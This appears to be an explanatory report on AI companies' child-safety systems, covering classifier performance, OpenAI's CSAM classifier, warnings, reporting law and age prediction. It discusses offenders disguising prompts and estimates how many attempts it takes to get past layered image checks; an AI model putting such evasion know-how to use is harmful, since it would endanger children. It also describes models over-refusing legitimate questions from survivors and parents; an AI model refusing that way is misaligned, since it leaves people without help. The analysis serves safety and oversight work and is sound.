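Companies generally do not accept fiction as an excuse. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of the constitution, banned sexual content involving minors in fictional text as well as in images, audio and video. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy rules out sexualising minors in fictional settings or role-play. But OpenAI also describes stories that put minors in "sexually inappropriate and/or abusive situations" as violations. Taken literally, that would cover a serious novel about an abused child, even one that leaves the abuse off the page. The Model Spec's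 narrower ban on sexual content is a better guide to what a novelist should be able to write.

Drawings get much the same treatment. Meta's platform standards cover depictions of children who are not real, including art and AI-generated images, if they have a human likeness. Countries differ on whether a drawing can be CSAM, so a single ban also means a global service doesn't have to apply a different rule in each country.

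The 2025 Model Spec permitted neutral, non-graphic discussion of sex-related topics involving minors, such as health information or historical context. Under that rule, a parent could ask about a child's rash, and a teacher could plan a lesson on puberty. Photographs are harder to judge, because a picture of the rash may look much like the images the classifier is meant to detect.

A survivor who describes what happened to them may use many of the same words as someone requesting an abusive story. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, on how AI systems should respond to people who disclose abuse. The three companies are competitors, and their joint request in late 2026 suggests that none of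 them was satisfied with its own approach.

### Screening the prompt and the picture

The simplest way to screen a prompt is to compare it with a list of words and web addresses associated with abuse. OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation alongside classifiers that score text, images and audio in real time. Lists are quick and cheap, but they miss requests that avoid the listed words, which a classifier can recognise by their meaning.

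OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free service that developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can use to score text and images. It can return the scores alongside a generated answer. The service has a category for sexual content involving people under 18, but OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that this category works only on text and that the service does not replace dedicated CSAM detection. An app that relied on the service alone could miss an abuse photograph even if it blocked a written request.

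A story can turn sexual gradually without any one message looking alarming, so OpenAI says it uses "context-aware classifiers" in addition to checks on individual prompts.

Training these systems is difficult because offenders disguise their requests. Developers usually teach a model to refuse by showing it similar prompts, but Kale and colleagues list the shortage of realistic examples among the open problems in detecting both abusive prompts and abusive outputs. They add that text-to-image models are particularly vulnerable to disguised requests. A large company can learn from attempts on its own service, but a new company has seen few.

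Checking the generated image helps catch disguised requests. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, text classifiers can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A separate model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then checks everything that goes into the generator and the picture that comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how these two checks work together.

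OpenAI tested the system in April 2026 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images of all kinds, including violence and adult sexual content. An automated grader assessed each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether the image broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of the forbidden images each check would have caught. It ran the test in the standard "instant" mode and in a "thinking" mode, where the system reasons before generating an image.

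| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 images (3.9%) | 58 images (12.5%) |

The image check did better in both modes, but the prompt check still caught 60 pictures in instant mode that the image check missed. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss about 2.9% of the offending pictures in instant mode (12.7% × 22.8%), or 20 images. Both actually missed 27, so a picture that gets past one check is somewhat more likely than average to get past the other. Multiplying the layers' failure rates will therefore slightly overestimate the strength of a layered system.

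The model produced far fewer forbidden pictures in thinking mode than in instant mode, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture. The checks missed a larger share of those that remained, perhaps because the obvious cases were already gone. As a result, forbidden pictures got past both checks at nearly the same rate, in about 0.9% of all attempts in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode.

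OpenAI reports this as 99.1% and 99.2% safe outputs. Those figures are correct for a single attempt, but a determined user makes many. Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success. By that measure, instant mode would take about 340 attempts. That is still decent protection on a hosted service, where repeated blocked requests should draw attention to an account long before then.

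None of these figures is specific to CSAM. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for the higher-risk categories around minors, but the system card gives no separate results for them. Protection in those categories could be much stronger than the average, since the company has strong reason to set stricter thresholds. The card also doesn't show how often the system blocked harmless pictures.

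### Wrongful refusals

A service that refused every request mentioning a child would catch all abuse requests but be useless to parents. Real services make a less extreme version of this tradeoff, refusing some legitimate requests in order to catch more abuse. Companies have more reason to publish how many abuse attempts they blocked than how many legitimate requests they refused, and nobody outside the companies knows how often those mistaken refusals happen.

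Some mistakes do much more harm than others. Someone who cannot get a cartoon of a toddler in a bath for a greeting card loses very little. A fourteen-year-old who asks whether what an uncle did was abuse, and gets a notice about prohibited content, may conclude that the subject is shameful and not ask anyone else. A mistaken flag can also lead to a warning or a ban.

A model can always comply with an absolute ban by refusing, which gives it an easy way out of any difficult conversation. In its constitution, Anthropic therefore reserves absolute bans for flagrant cases and asks Claude to use judgement in uncertain ones, where it treats needless refusal as a drawback. This seems right for text but works less well for images, where the model has less context and a wrong guess could create CSAM.

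A service can also decline a request without ending the conversation. A model can decline to write a sexual scene about a survivor's childhood and still help the survivor write to a therapist. If a child reports that sexual images of them are on a service, OpenAI advises developers to direct the child to a removal service, such as Report Remove in the UK or NCMEC's Take It Down. If a child is in immediate danger, the developer should refer the case to the emergency services and tell the child how to reach them. An app can do neither if its prompt classifier ends the conversation before the model answers.

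Outsiders could measure wrongful refusals much more easily than missed abuse. Testing whether a generator will make CSAM is illegal in the United States, but anyone may write five hundred questions that a paediatrician, a novelist or a survivor might ask, send them to each assistant and count the refusals. Such a test would also discourage companies from improving their safety figures by refusing more requests.

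### Known images and new ones

Checking uploaded images matters even on a service that only writes text. OpenAI has found users who upload abuse images and ask ChatGPT to describe them in detail, and others who upload them as part of sexual role-play.

Hash matching is the first check on uploads. OpenAI compares them with fingerprints of images that its child safety team flagged and with a library from Thorn. The method has a big advantage over a classifier, because a person has already judged the original and the software only has to match it, without estimating anyone's age or interpreting what the picture shows.

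But an image can get onto the list only after somebody has found it, assessed it and shared its fingerprint. The list therefore misses new images, such as a photograph an abuser took this morning or a picture a teenager sent an hour ago to someone who is now blackmailing them. Loosening the match does not help, because a new picture is not an altered copy of a listed one. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, cites sextortion and AI-generated CSAM among the reasons classifiers have become more important.

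Hash matching works least well on the output of image generators, because nearly every picture they make is new. NCMEC keeps a list of hashes of AI-generated CSAM, which helps services recognise those pictures when someone uploads them later, but it cannot help the service that first generates a picture.

Services therefore need classifiers for new images. Before November 2026, OpenAI recommended two classifiers to developers, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, which ranks images by how urgently a person should review them. Runway runs a hash check and a CSAM classifier on every user upload, and uses other classifiers to look for attempts to create CSAM. A good classifier would catch many known images too, but hash matching takes little computation and may catch some that the classifier misses, so it makes sense to use both.

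### OpenAI's image classifier

OpenAI announced its own image classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, dated 16 November 2026, and offers it free to vetted organisations. Applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST says other free tools of this kind have the same condition. It has built the classifier into Coop, its free review software, so that small companies can meet the condition without writing their own system.

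The classifier gives one signal for whether an image may be CSAM and another for whether it may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other widely available classifier has the second signal. A company already knows that its own generator's images are AI-generated, so this second signal is most useful for uploads. A reviewer with a long queue could start with images that look like abuse and don't look generated, since those are the most likely to show a child the police could find. Ignoring the rest would be a mistake, because a partly generated image may still show real abuse.

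NCMEC helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier, which OpenAI could not have done alone because of the legal limits on training with CSAM. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes the training and test data as access-controlled material from past NCMEC cases.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. As Newsroom America reports, it estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. These are two ways of stating one result. Suppose the old tool flags F images, of which T are abusive, so its precision is T/F. The new one flags 0.52F images and finds about the same T, so its precision is T/(0.52F). Dividing the second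 by the first gives

1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9

which agrees with "about twice as likely".

This is an improvement for the people who review the images, since they would see half as many to find the same number of abusive ones. But the comparison doesn't show how accurate either tool is. Precision could have risen from 40% to 77% or from 4% to 7.7%. It also doesn't show that the classifier finds most abusive images, because both tools could miss the same large share.

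Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different kind of figure.

At fal, which hosts image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This figure measures precision only for the images the classifier was most certain about, and it does not measure how much abuse the classifier missed. A company that also acted on less certain flags would find more abuse but have more false alarms.

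At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This share depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as the classifier's accuracy, so it measures neither precision nor recall. Some correct flags may not have led to a ban, for instance if several concerned the same account. The classifier may therefore have been right more than a quarter of the time, and the share doesn't show that it did three times worse than at fal.

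SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This recall figure covers only one kind of material. It is encouraging because age is hard to judge in drawings, where adults often have large eyes and small bodies. However, SafetyKit's result does not include a false alarm rate, and a classifier could reach 90% by flagging nearly every cartoon.

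All three results come from partners that OpenAI chose for early access. They show that the classifier can find abuse on services other than ChatGPT, but another company can't use them to predict the numbers it would see on its own service.

### Why most flags can still be wrong

On most services, abuse is so rare that even a very accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million images, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier detects 90% of the abusive images, or 90, and wrongly flags 0.01% of the innocent ones, or about 1,000.

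- It correctly flags 90 of the 100 abusive images.
- It wrongly flags 0.01% of the other 9,999,900 images, which is about 1,000.
- It flags about 1,090 images in total, and 90 out of 1,090 is 8%.

So even if a classifier correctly clears 99.99% of innocent images, 92% of the images it flags are innocent. If the company automatically banned every flagged user, it would ban about eleven innocent people for each guilty one, assuming one image per person.

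The same classifier would have a precision above 99.9% on a test set in which half the images are abusive. This is why, as ROOST notes, precision on a prepared test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. The 72% at fal therefore depends partly on how much abuse people send to fal, as well as on how high fal set the threshold.

If OpenAI's improvement cut flags on the illustrative service by 48% and kept the same 90 correct ones, about 567 flags would remain and precision would rise from 8% to 16%. Most flagged images would still be innocent, but if reviewers spent a minute on each, their work would fall from about 18 hours to nine and a half.

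Companies therefore need people to make the final decision. Runway reviews every flagged item by hand and reports those its reviewers confirm; it made 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. A much larger service may find this impossible. OpenAI advises developers with riskier products to have people review "high-confidence or high-severity signals". This uses reviewers' time well and spares them some distressing images, but the company must still decide what to do with the uncertain flags, which need human review most.

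Human review can correct false alarms, but it does little about images the classifier missed. At OpenAI, human experts review a case only after a classifier has flagged it. On a social network, other users might see an abusive image and report it. Usually only the user sees a chatbot conversation, so if the software misses something, probably nobody else will ever see it.

Wider detection will also affect the public statistics. According to ROOST, a small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. If a free classifier leads some of these providers to start looking for abuse material, the number of reports will rise even if the amount of abuse does not, so an increase in 2027 could reflect better detection.

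### Which children the classifier misses

Average recall can hide large differences between groups of children. OpenAI (2026) published a model card alongside its classifier, giving results by age, race and sex. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. Companies have long avoided publishing such figures, partly because they fear criticism or legal liability, and the first to publish is easy to single out.

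Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images in which the child was tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed images tagged as Black two and a half to four times as often as images in the other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is much more likely to go undetected.

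Rodriguez and colleagues do not establish the cause. The training data came from past NCMEC cases, and a classifier trained on other material, such as the UK police's database of abuse images, could perform quite differently. They also caution that US racial categories poorly measure how people look, which makes the problem harder to trace. Gaps caused by skin tone, lighting or image quality would each need a different remedy.

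The classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST. OpenAI had not tested it on video when it published the card, which is an important gap because AI-generated abuse videos are increasing rapidly. A service can run the classifier on individual frames of a video, but nobody has published how well that works.

A company could catch more of the missed images by lowering the threshold for everyone, but on the illustrative service with 10 million images, each additional 0.01% of innocent images flagged would add 1,000 false alarms. Using a lower threshold only for Black children would require the system to guess each child's race first, and some of those guesses would be wrong. More and better training examples would be a better solution, but OpenAI depends on organisations such as NCMEC to provide them.

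Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the cause and show improvement. They are not entirely independent, because one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, a partner in the launch. But their main argument is convincing. Earlier research found similar disparities in other moderation systems, and no other maker of a CSAM classifier has published comparable figures. A company that rejected OpenAI's classifier because of this result would have to choose one whose gap is unknown and could be wider.

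## Warnings, account bans and reports to the authorities

A service that concludes a user was looking for abuse material can warn them, suspend or close their account, or report them to NCMEC. In September 2025 OpenAI said its staff reported every instance of CSAM, including requests for it, and immediately banned the user's account.

OpenAI announced a graduated response to violations on ChatGPT on 16 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, users who try to find abusive material now see a warning that explains the consequences and tells them where to get help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

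A warning can't replace a report that the law requires. US companies must report apparent CSAM they know about, so milder steps such as warnings make most sense for written requests where no abuse image exists. In 2025, for example, OpenAI banned users who tried to get sexual stories about minors, but reported them to NCMEC only when apparent CSAM was involved.

A company might warn users before permanently banning them because it can't direct them to help once they are gone, and some banned users open new accounts anyway. OpenAI has a team that looks for banned users who return. One risk of a warning is that a committed offender learns that the company has noticed, possibly before the police know anything.

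Enforcement is less direct in apps that other developers build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI tells the developer about a violation and gives them a chance to ban the user. If the developer fails to fix a persistent pattern of violations, OpenAI bans the developer. OpenAI also asks developers to attach to their requests a "safety identifier" that links a violation to a particular user.

### Do warnings change behaviour?

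In February 2021, Pornhub began warning UK users who entered search terms associated with CSAM. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot with scripted answers that directed people to Stop It Now, a confidential service run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a UK child protection charity. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that almost 82% of the 2.2 million sessions with a warning had only one. The foundation's own report, *The power of warnings to prevent online child sexual abuse* (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026), treats this as evidence that one warning usually stops people. But many users might have made only one such search anyway, and the evaluation had no data from before the warnings began.

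Comparing searches with the chatbot on and off gave better evidence of its effect. In July 2021, when Pornhub showed only the warning, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The share was 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was also running, and 0.088% in July 2023, after Pornhub had turned the chatbot off. The rise in 2023 suggests that the chatbot had some effect, although Pornhub had also changed the warning's wording twice in the previous two months. Very few people sought help, with about 2.8 million displays of the chatbot leading to 490 recorded visits to the Stop It Now website, or roughly one in 5,700.

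Google has a larger and better-designed study, which compares a new warning with an old one. Until February 2025, the box above Google's results for CSAM-related searches mostly told people how to report abuse material. The new version emphasised the consequences of looking for it and linked to therapeutic services. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared nine countries that got the new box with five that had no box at all. They measured how often someone made another such search in the same session, and calculated

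effect = (change in the nine countries) − (change in the five countries)

The subtraction removes any trend that affected both groups equally. This left a fall of 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). For every 1,000 sessions with a CSAM-related search, about 38 fewer included a second one. The fall was 5.6 points when the researchers used only European countries. Another check, which compared different languages within the same countries, failed because the groups were already on different trends before the change.

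The study can't show how well a warning works compared with no warning, since people in the nine countries had seen the old one for years. Its data also include some innocent searches. After a former politician was arrested in Denmark in March 2025, people used Google to read about the case, and the researchers think this distorted their comparison for two weeks. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Google, but the helplines' own records also show more visitors after the change. The increase ranged from about one more visitor a day in Ireland to 58 in Germany, where the estimate was very uncertain.

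*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested different warning messages on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web. Ahmia blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 banned terms and shows a warning instead of results. Over 140 days it showed 3.1 million warnings. For the second half of that period, the researchers rotated eight persuasive messages and a neutral one, and on every tenth day they assigned the messages at random. The random days are the strongest part of the design, because differences between messages on the same day can't come from news or the day of the week.

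All eight persuasive messages led more people to click on a help link than the neutral message did. The most effective one said that searching for and viewing such images adds to the harm to children. It raised the odds of a click by 76%, equivalent to raising the click rate from the neutral message's 12.2% to roughly 20%. Across the whole campaign, the click rate rose from 8.7% to 15.7%, partly because the researchers had also simplified the page. But the share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably fall. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so some people may have stopped searching while others started.

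The click rates are so different (0.73% of sessions on Google, 15.7% of warnings on Ahmia) that a company can't use either to predict its own. Ahmia's page offers little except ways to get help, whereas Google still shows filtered results. Ahmia also treats some general sexual terms as signs of interest in CSAM, which is reasonable for that search engine but would flag enormous numbers of innocent people on other services.

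A click also doesn't show that someone's behaviour changed. *Engagement in a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses* describes the best evidence on what happens afterwards, a 2022 trial of an anonymous online programme, Prevent It. The 76 people who used it reported a small but statistically significant fall in weekly viewing of abuse material, compared with 78 who used a placebo programme. They were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, so the effect could be smaller for people who click out of alarm or curiosity.

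Warnings can also wear off. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's warnings on various platforms appeared about 70 million times in 2024 and 2025, and 682,730 users clicked through. On Mega, a cloud storage company and the largest source of clicks, the click rate has declined since May 2024. Smith and colleagues think people may be getting used to the message, and report that new versions on Google and Bing revived interest. Bailey, Allen and colleagues (2022) interviewed arrested offenders for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* and found that the few who had seen online warnings had ignored them. This is weak evidence against warnings, because people who stopped after a warning would be less likely to be arrested and interviewed.

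For ChatGPT, the evidence supports including a warning and testing its wording, but none of these evaluations tested a 24-hour pause. The pause could make the warning more effective by interrupting the user for longer, or it could send them to another service. ChatGPT also has an advantage over a dark web search engine because logged-in users have good reason to believe that the company could identify them. According to Newsroom America, Joel Scanlan, who worked on the Pornhub and Ahmia studies, independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages for OpenAI. It would help if more such evaluations came from outside the small group of people who also advise on the warnings.

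### What happens after a report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they know about it. Since the REPORT Act of 2024, a very large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for the first failure. But the section does not require providers to monitor their users or search for abuse material, so a company that never looks for it may have nothing to report.

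This gap is partly deliberate. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, and if Congress ordered companies to search their users' files, courts might treat the companies as government agents. Defendants could then try to exclude evidence that a company had found without a warrant. Voluntary searches largely avoid this problem, but children's protection then depends on how thoroughly each company chooses to search.

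The company must preserve the contents of a report for one year after making it. Before the 2024 act, the period was 90 days, which was often too short for police to get to the case. So if OpenAI reports a conversation and removes it from the user's account, the company must still keep what it reported.

NCMEC's staff look for signs that a child is in immediate danger, try to work out where the user is, and pass the report to the appropriate police force. They do not arrest or prosecute anyone themselves. In the United States, the report often goes to one of the regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. Investigators then usually need a legal order to find out who was using an internet address, and a warrant to search that person's home and devices.

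How the company reviewed the file can affect how quickly police can act. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police should have obtained a warrant before opening images that Google had reported after a hash match, because nobody at Google had looked at them. Other appeals courts have been more permissive. Investigators can often open a file without a warrant if a company employee has already viewed it and the report says so.

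The law also lets companies decide most of what a report contains, which helps explain how Amazon could send over a million reports without the details needed to find an offender or a child. Reports from chatbot companies can also include an abuse image that someone uploaded but leave out what they asked the AI to do with it. Investigators then may not be able to tell whether the user wanted a description, a new image or something else.

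OpenAI says it investigates further when it sees evidence of ongoing abuse, and sends NCMEC a supplemental report for priority handling. In November 2026 it also offered police child-safety units a tool that searches long chat logs, identifies possible connections and builds timelines, with links to the original material. Investigators need these links to check a summary against what the person wrote. The tool will help with reports that contain too much text, but it can't recover an address or a prompt that the company left out.

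### What report counts measure

OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, about 79 times the 947 it sent in the first half of 2024, according to a December 2025 article in Wired. ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users as a year earlier, so reports per user rose roughly twentyfold. OpenAI had also added more ways to upload images and invested in its capacity to review reports. All three changes would increase the number of reports even if the proportion of users who wanted abuse material stayed the same.

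The number of reports also depends on how much content a company puts in each one. OpenAI's 947 reports in early 2024 covered 3,252 pieces of content, or more than three each. A year later, it sent about one report per piece. The amount of content reported rose 23-fold over that year, which is still a large increase but far smaller than the increase in the number of reports.

National totals have the same problem. CyberTipline reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun letting companies combine related reports about a single viral image. They rose to 21.3 million in 2025, but Amazon's training-data scans contributed 1.1 million of those. Umbach and colleagues warn that the totals include duplicates and false positives but miss material that offenders hide with encryption.

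Counts of files flagged by detection tools are much larger than counts of reports, and the two are easy to confuse. Thorn's *2025 Impact* says its customers found 5.3 million suspected CSAM files in 2025. Hash matching found 1.5 million of these, and classifiers flagged the other 3.8 million. The number of companies using the tools grew by 43% that year, so Thorn's total could have risen without any increase in abuse.

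A count would be more informative if the company also published how many users it had, how many files it scanned, how many flags its reviewers rejected and whether it had changed its methods. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a low count means that the product is safe or that the company is not looking for abuse.

### Sharing signals between companies

A banned user can move to another service that has no record of them. Lantern, a programme that the Tech Coalition launched in November 2023, lets companies warn one another by sharing signals such as email addresses, usernames, image hashes and web addresses. In the pilot, Mega shared web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Facebook pages and Instagram accounts. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had begun to take part.

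Lantern could be particularly useful to AI companies because they often see only part of an offence. Someone might use an assistant to write messages to a child and then send them on a social network. The assistant's developer can't tell whether the child received them, and the social network doesn't have access to the earlier conversation.

Sharing signals also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly links an email address to child abuse, and others close the accounts that use it, an innocent person could lose their email, photographs and work files without learning where the accusation began. The Tech Coalition says that a signal is a clue rather than proof, and that each company must investigate for itself before acting. This is a good rule, but it works only if the receiving company has evidence of its own.

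### When someone discloses abuse

Victims also trigger systems designed to detect offenders. When Google redesigned its search warning, experts pointed out that some people who see it are survivors who want to report images of themselves, or relatives trying to help someone. Google therefore included victim support and reporting services alongside help for people worried about their own behaviour.

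A chatbot needs to offer more than a list of links, because people may tell it about abuse. A child who describes abuse to ChatGPT may believe that they have now told someone who will act, but nobody at OpenAI will read it unless a classifier flags it. This problem should be a priority in the guidance that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commissioned from the Tech Coalition. A chatbot should explain that telling it is not the same as telling a person, and should help the child contact someone who can protect them. It shouldn't promise to keep a secret, since the company may have to make a report.

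Other people disclose that they are afraid of what they might do. *First Evaluation of a Novel Live-Chat Service for Preventing Child Sexual Abuse* (Gregg, Kalebic and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months of a text service linked to Stop It Now. The 104 people who used it were significantly younger than the 985 who used the phone line, and more than half of each group wanted help with their own inappropriate activities. These services are anonymous, which ChatGPT generally is not. If OpenAI treats a request for help as a violation, it will punish people for seeking the help that ChatGPT's warnings are meant to encourage.

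### Wrongful accusations and private chats

The best-known wrongful accusation, reported by The New York Times in 2022, involved photos rather than a chatbot. A San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before an appointment. Google flagged the images, closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

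OpenAI's graduated scheme would limit the damage from some mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly flags one innocent request in 10,000, and a user makes 1,000 innocent requests. If the errors are independent, the user has about a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.015% chance of three or more. A company that closed accounts after one flag would therefore wrongly close about 600 times as many as a company that waited for three.

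In practice, the classifier's errors won't be independent. A paediatric nurse or a survivor writing a memoir may ask similar questions every day, and a classifier that wrongly flags one will probably flag the next. So repeated flags are much weaker evidence of guilt than the calculation suggests. A person should read the conversations before the company closes an account, and someone who did not make that decision should hear any appeal.

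The privacy objection is harder to answer, because even a perfectly accurate system has to scan millions of innocent conversations to find the few harmful ones. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and fears, often more frankly than they would tell a friend. OpenAI replies that only trained experts on the responsible teams can see what its systems flag.

Mega uses a less intrusive method. Its storage is encrypted, so it can't see users' files. When someone reports a public link to abuse material, Mega disables the account that hosts it and shows a warning to anyone who later tries to open the link. This relies on people reporting shared links, so it would catch almost none of the misuse in private chats. The reasonable compromise is to keep automated scanning narrow, limit who can read what it flags, and publish how often reviewers find that the software was wrong.

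## Working out which users are children

A service that applies different rules on romantic role-play to adults and children has to work out which users are children. Methods of establishing a user's age are called age assurance. In 2025, the Australian Government published a trial of more than 60 age assurance technologies from 48 vendors. The government divides these methods into three kinds. Verification matches a person to a document, estimation uses physical features such as a face, and inference uses existing information about the user.

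### What each method uses and how it fails

The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth at sign-up. This costs almost nothing and collects little data, but nobody checks the answer. Almost all the errors are children claiming to be older, since they may gain something by it, while hardly any adult benefits from claiming to be fifteen. A service can therefore usually believe a user who claims to be under 18, but a claim to be 30 is weak evidence that the user is an adult.

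Age prediction uses a model to infer whether a user is a teenager or an adult from patterns of use, such as activity that drops during school hours. Its main attraction is that most users never notice it. It can be wrong about anyone whose habits are unusual for their age. A teacher who spends every evening on algebra problems may look like a pupil, and a seventeen-year-old who runs a small online business may look like an adult. It also needs some usage history, so new accounts are harder to judge than old ones.

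In face-based estimation, the user submits a selfie and a model estimates their age, having learned from photographs of people of known ages. It doesn't need to identify anyone, and the service can delete the picture immediately. But faces are an imprecise guide to age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of these systems. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran the algorithms on 1,991 daily self-portraits of the artist Noah Kalina. Even the steadiest estimates had a standard deviation of about two years, and the algorithms mostly overestimated his age. Someone who looks old for their age will probably look old in the next selfie too, so a second attempt won't reliably correct the mistake.

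In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software compares the portrait with a live selfie. A genuine document gives an exact date of birth. The check fails if the document is forged or belongs to someone who looks similar, and it excludes people who have no document. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), the Australian trial's volume on age estimation, notes that younger people, recent migrants and First Nations Australians are less likely to have official identification.

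An app store or a device's operating system can also establish the user's age once and pass it to every app. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore has required app stores since April 2026 to stop under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps, such as dating services. The stores may check documents or credit cards, scan faces or analyse usage, and the age they pass on is only as accurate as that check. It is also the age of the device's owner, so a child using a parent's tablet will appear to be an adult.

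Services can combine these methods by starting with one that requires little of the user and using a stricter one if the result is uncertain. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* calls this successive validation, and ChatGPT uses a version of it.

### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI announced on 20 January 2026 that ChatGPT would estimate whether each consumer account belonged to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, adds the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI does not disclose how much weight it gives each signal.

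If the model estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits sensitive content, including sexual and romantic role-play. Since August 2026, these limits have been part of ChatGPT for Teens, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. The estimate can change, so an account may move to the teen version after months on the adult one.

OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. How much this protects children depends on how much confidence OpenAI requires. Requiring 99% confidence that a user is an adult would put many adults in teen mode, while requiring only 60% would treat many more teenagers as adults. OpenAI hasn't published the threshold it uses.

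If a new prediction moves an adult into teen mode, they keep their account and receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, handles verification and asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and stops predicting that user's age.

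In January, OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. But according to its later help page, adults moved into that version by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time, while others have to check whether their account offers the option. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in teen mode after the global rollout and considered verification by selfie or document an invasion of privacy.

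Classing minors as adults is the more serious error. OpenAI's system did this about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million children. The figure emerged during a dispute over a planned "adult mode" with erotic content. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the mode, and the company then postponed it indefinitely. The system may have improved since, though the Youth AI Safety Institute reported in October 2026 that its test accounts registered as adults never switched to teen mode.

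The 12% error rate is hard to judge without knowing how many adults the system wrongly flagged. OpenAI's descriptions of its system include neither figure.

### Character.AI, Meta, Google and Anthropic

Other companies use similar signals but act on the results differently, so a mistake does more harm on some products than on others. Character.AI has banned open-ended chats for under-18s since 2025. When it announced the ban, it said it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including Persona. An adult mistaken for a child there loses most of what the product offers, while an adult in ChatGPT's teen mode can still get help with tasks such as a tax return.

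Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use Claude. Koh calls it the strictest of the companies she compares, because everyone must register an account and Anthropic disables accounts it believes belong to minors. Wrongly flagging an adult as a minor is therefore unusually harmful, since the user may lose access to past work as well as future conversations.

Meta uses face-based age estimation on Instagram mainly when someone tries to change their date of birth, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme. This is a sensible time to check, because there is reason to doubt a user who changes their age from 15 to 19. But it misses children who entered a false date when they signed up and never changed it. Since 2025, Meta has also used AI to look for these accounts and move them to its teen settings.

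Google began estimating ages in the United States in 2025 from signals such as searches and the kinds of YouTube videos people watch. Android Authority notes that YouTube's tool makes mistakes too. Google has far more history on many of its users than a chatbot company could collect, but people can use its chatbot, Gemini, without signing in, which leaves no history from which to estimate their age. Google could give every signed-out user the teen safeguards, but this would annoy adults who prefer not to sign in.

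### Published error rates

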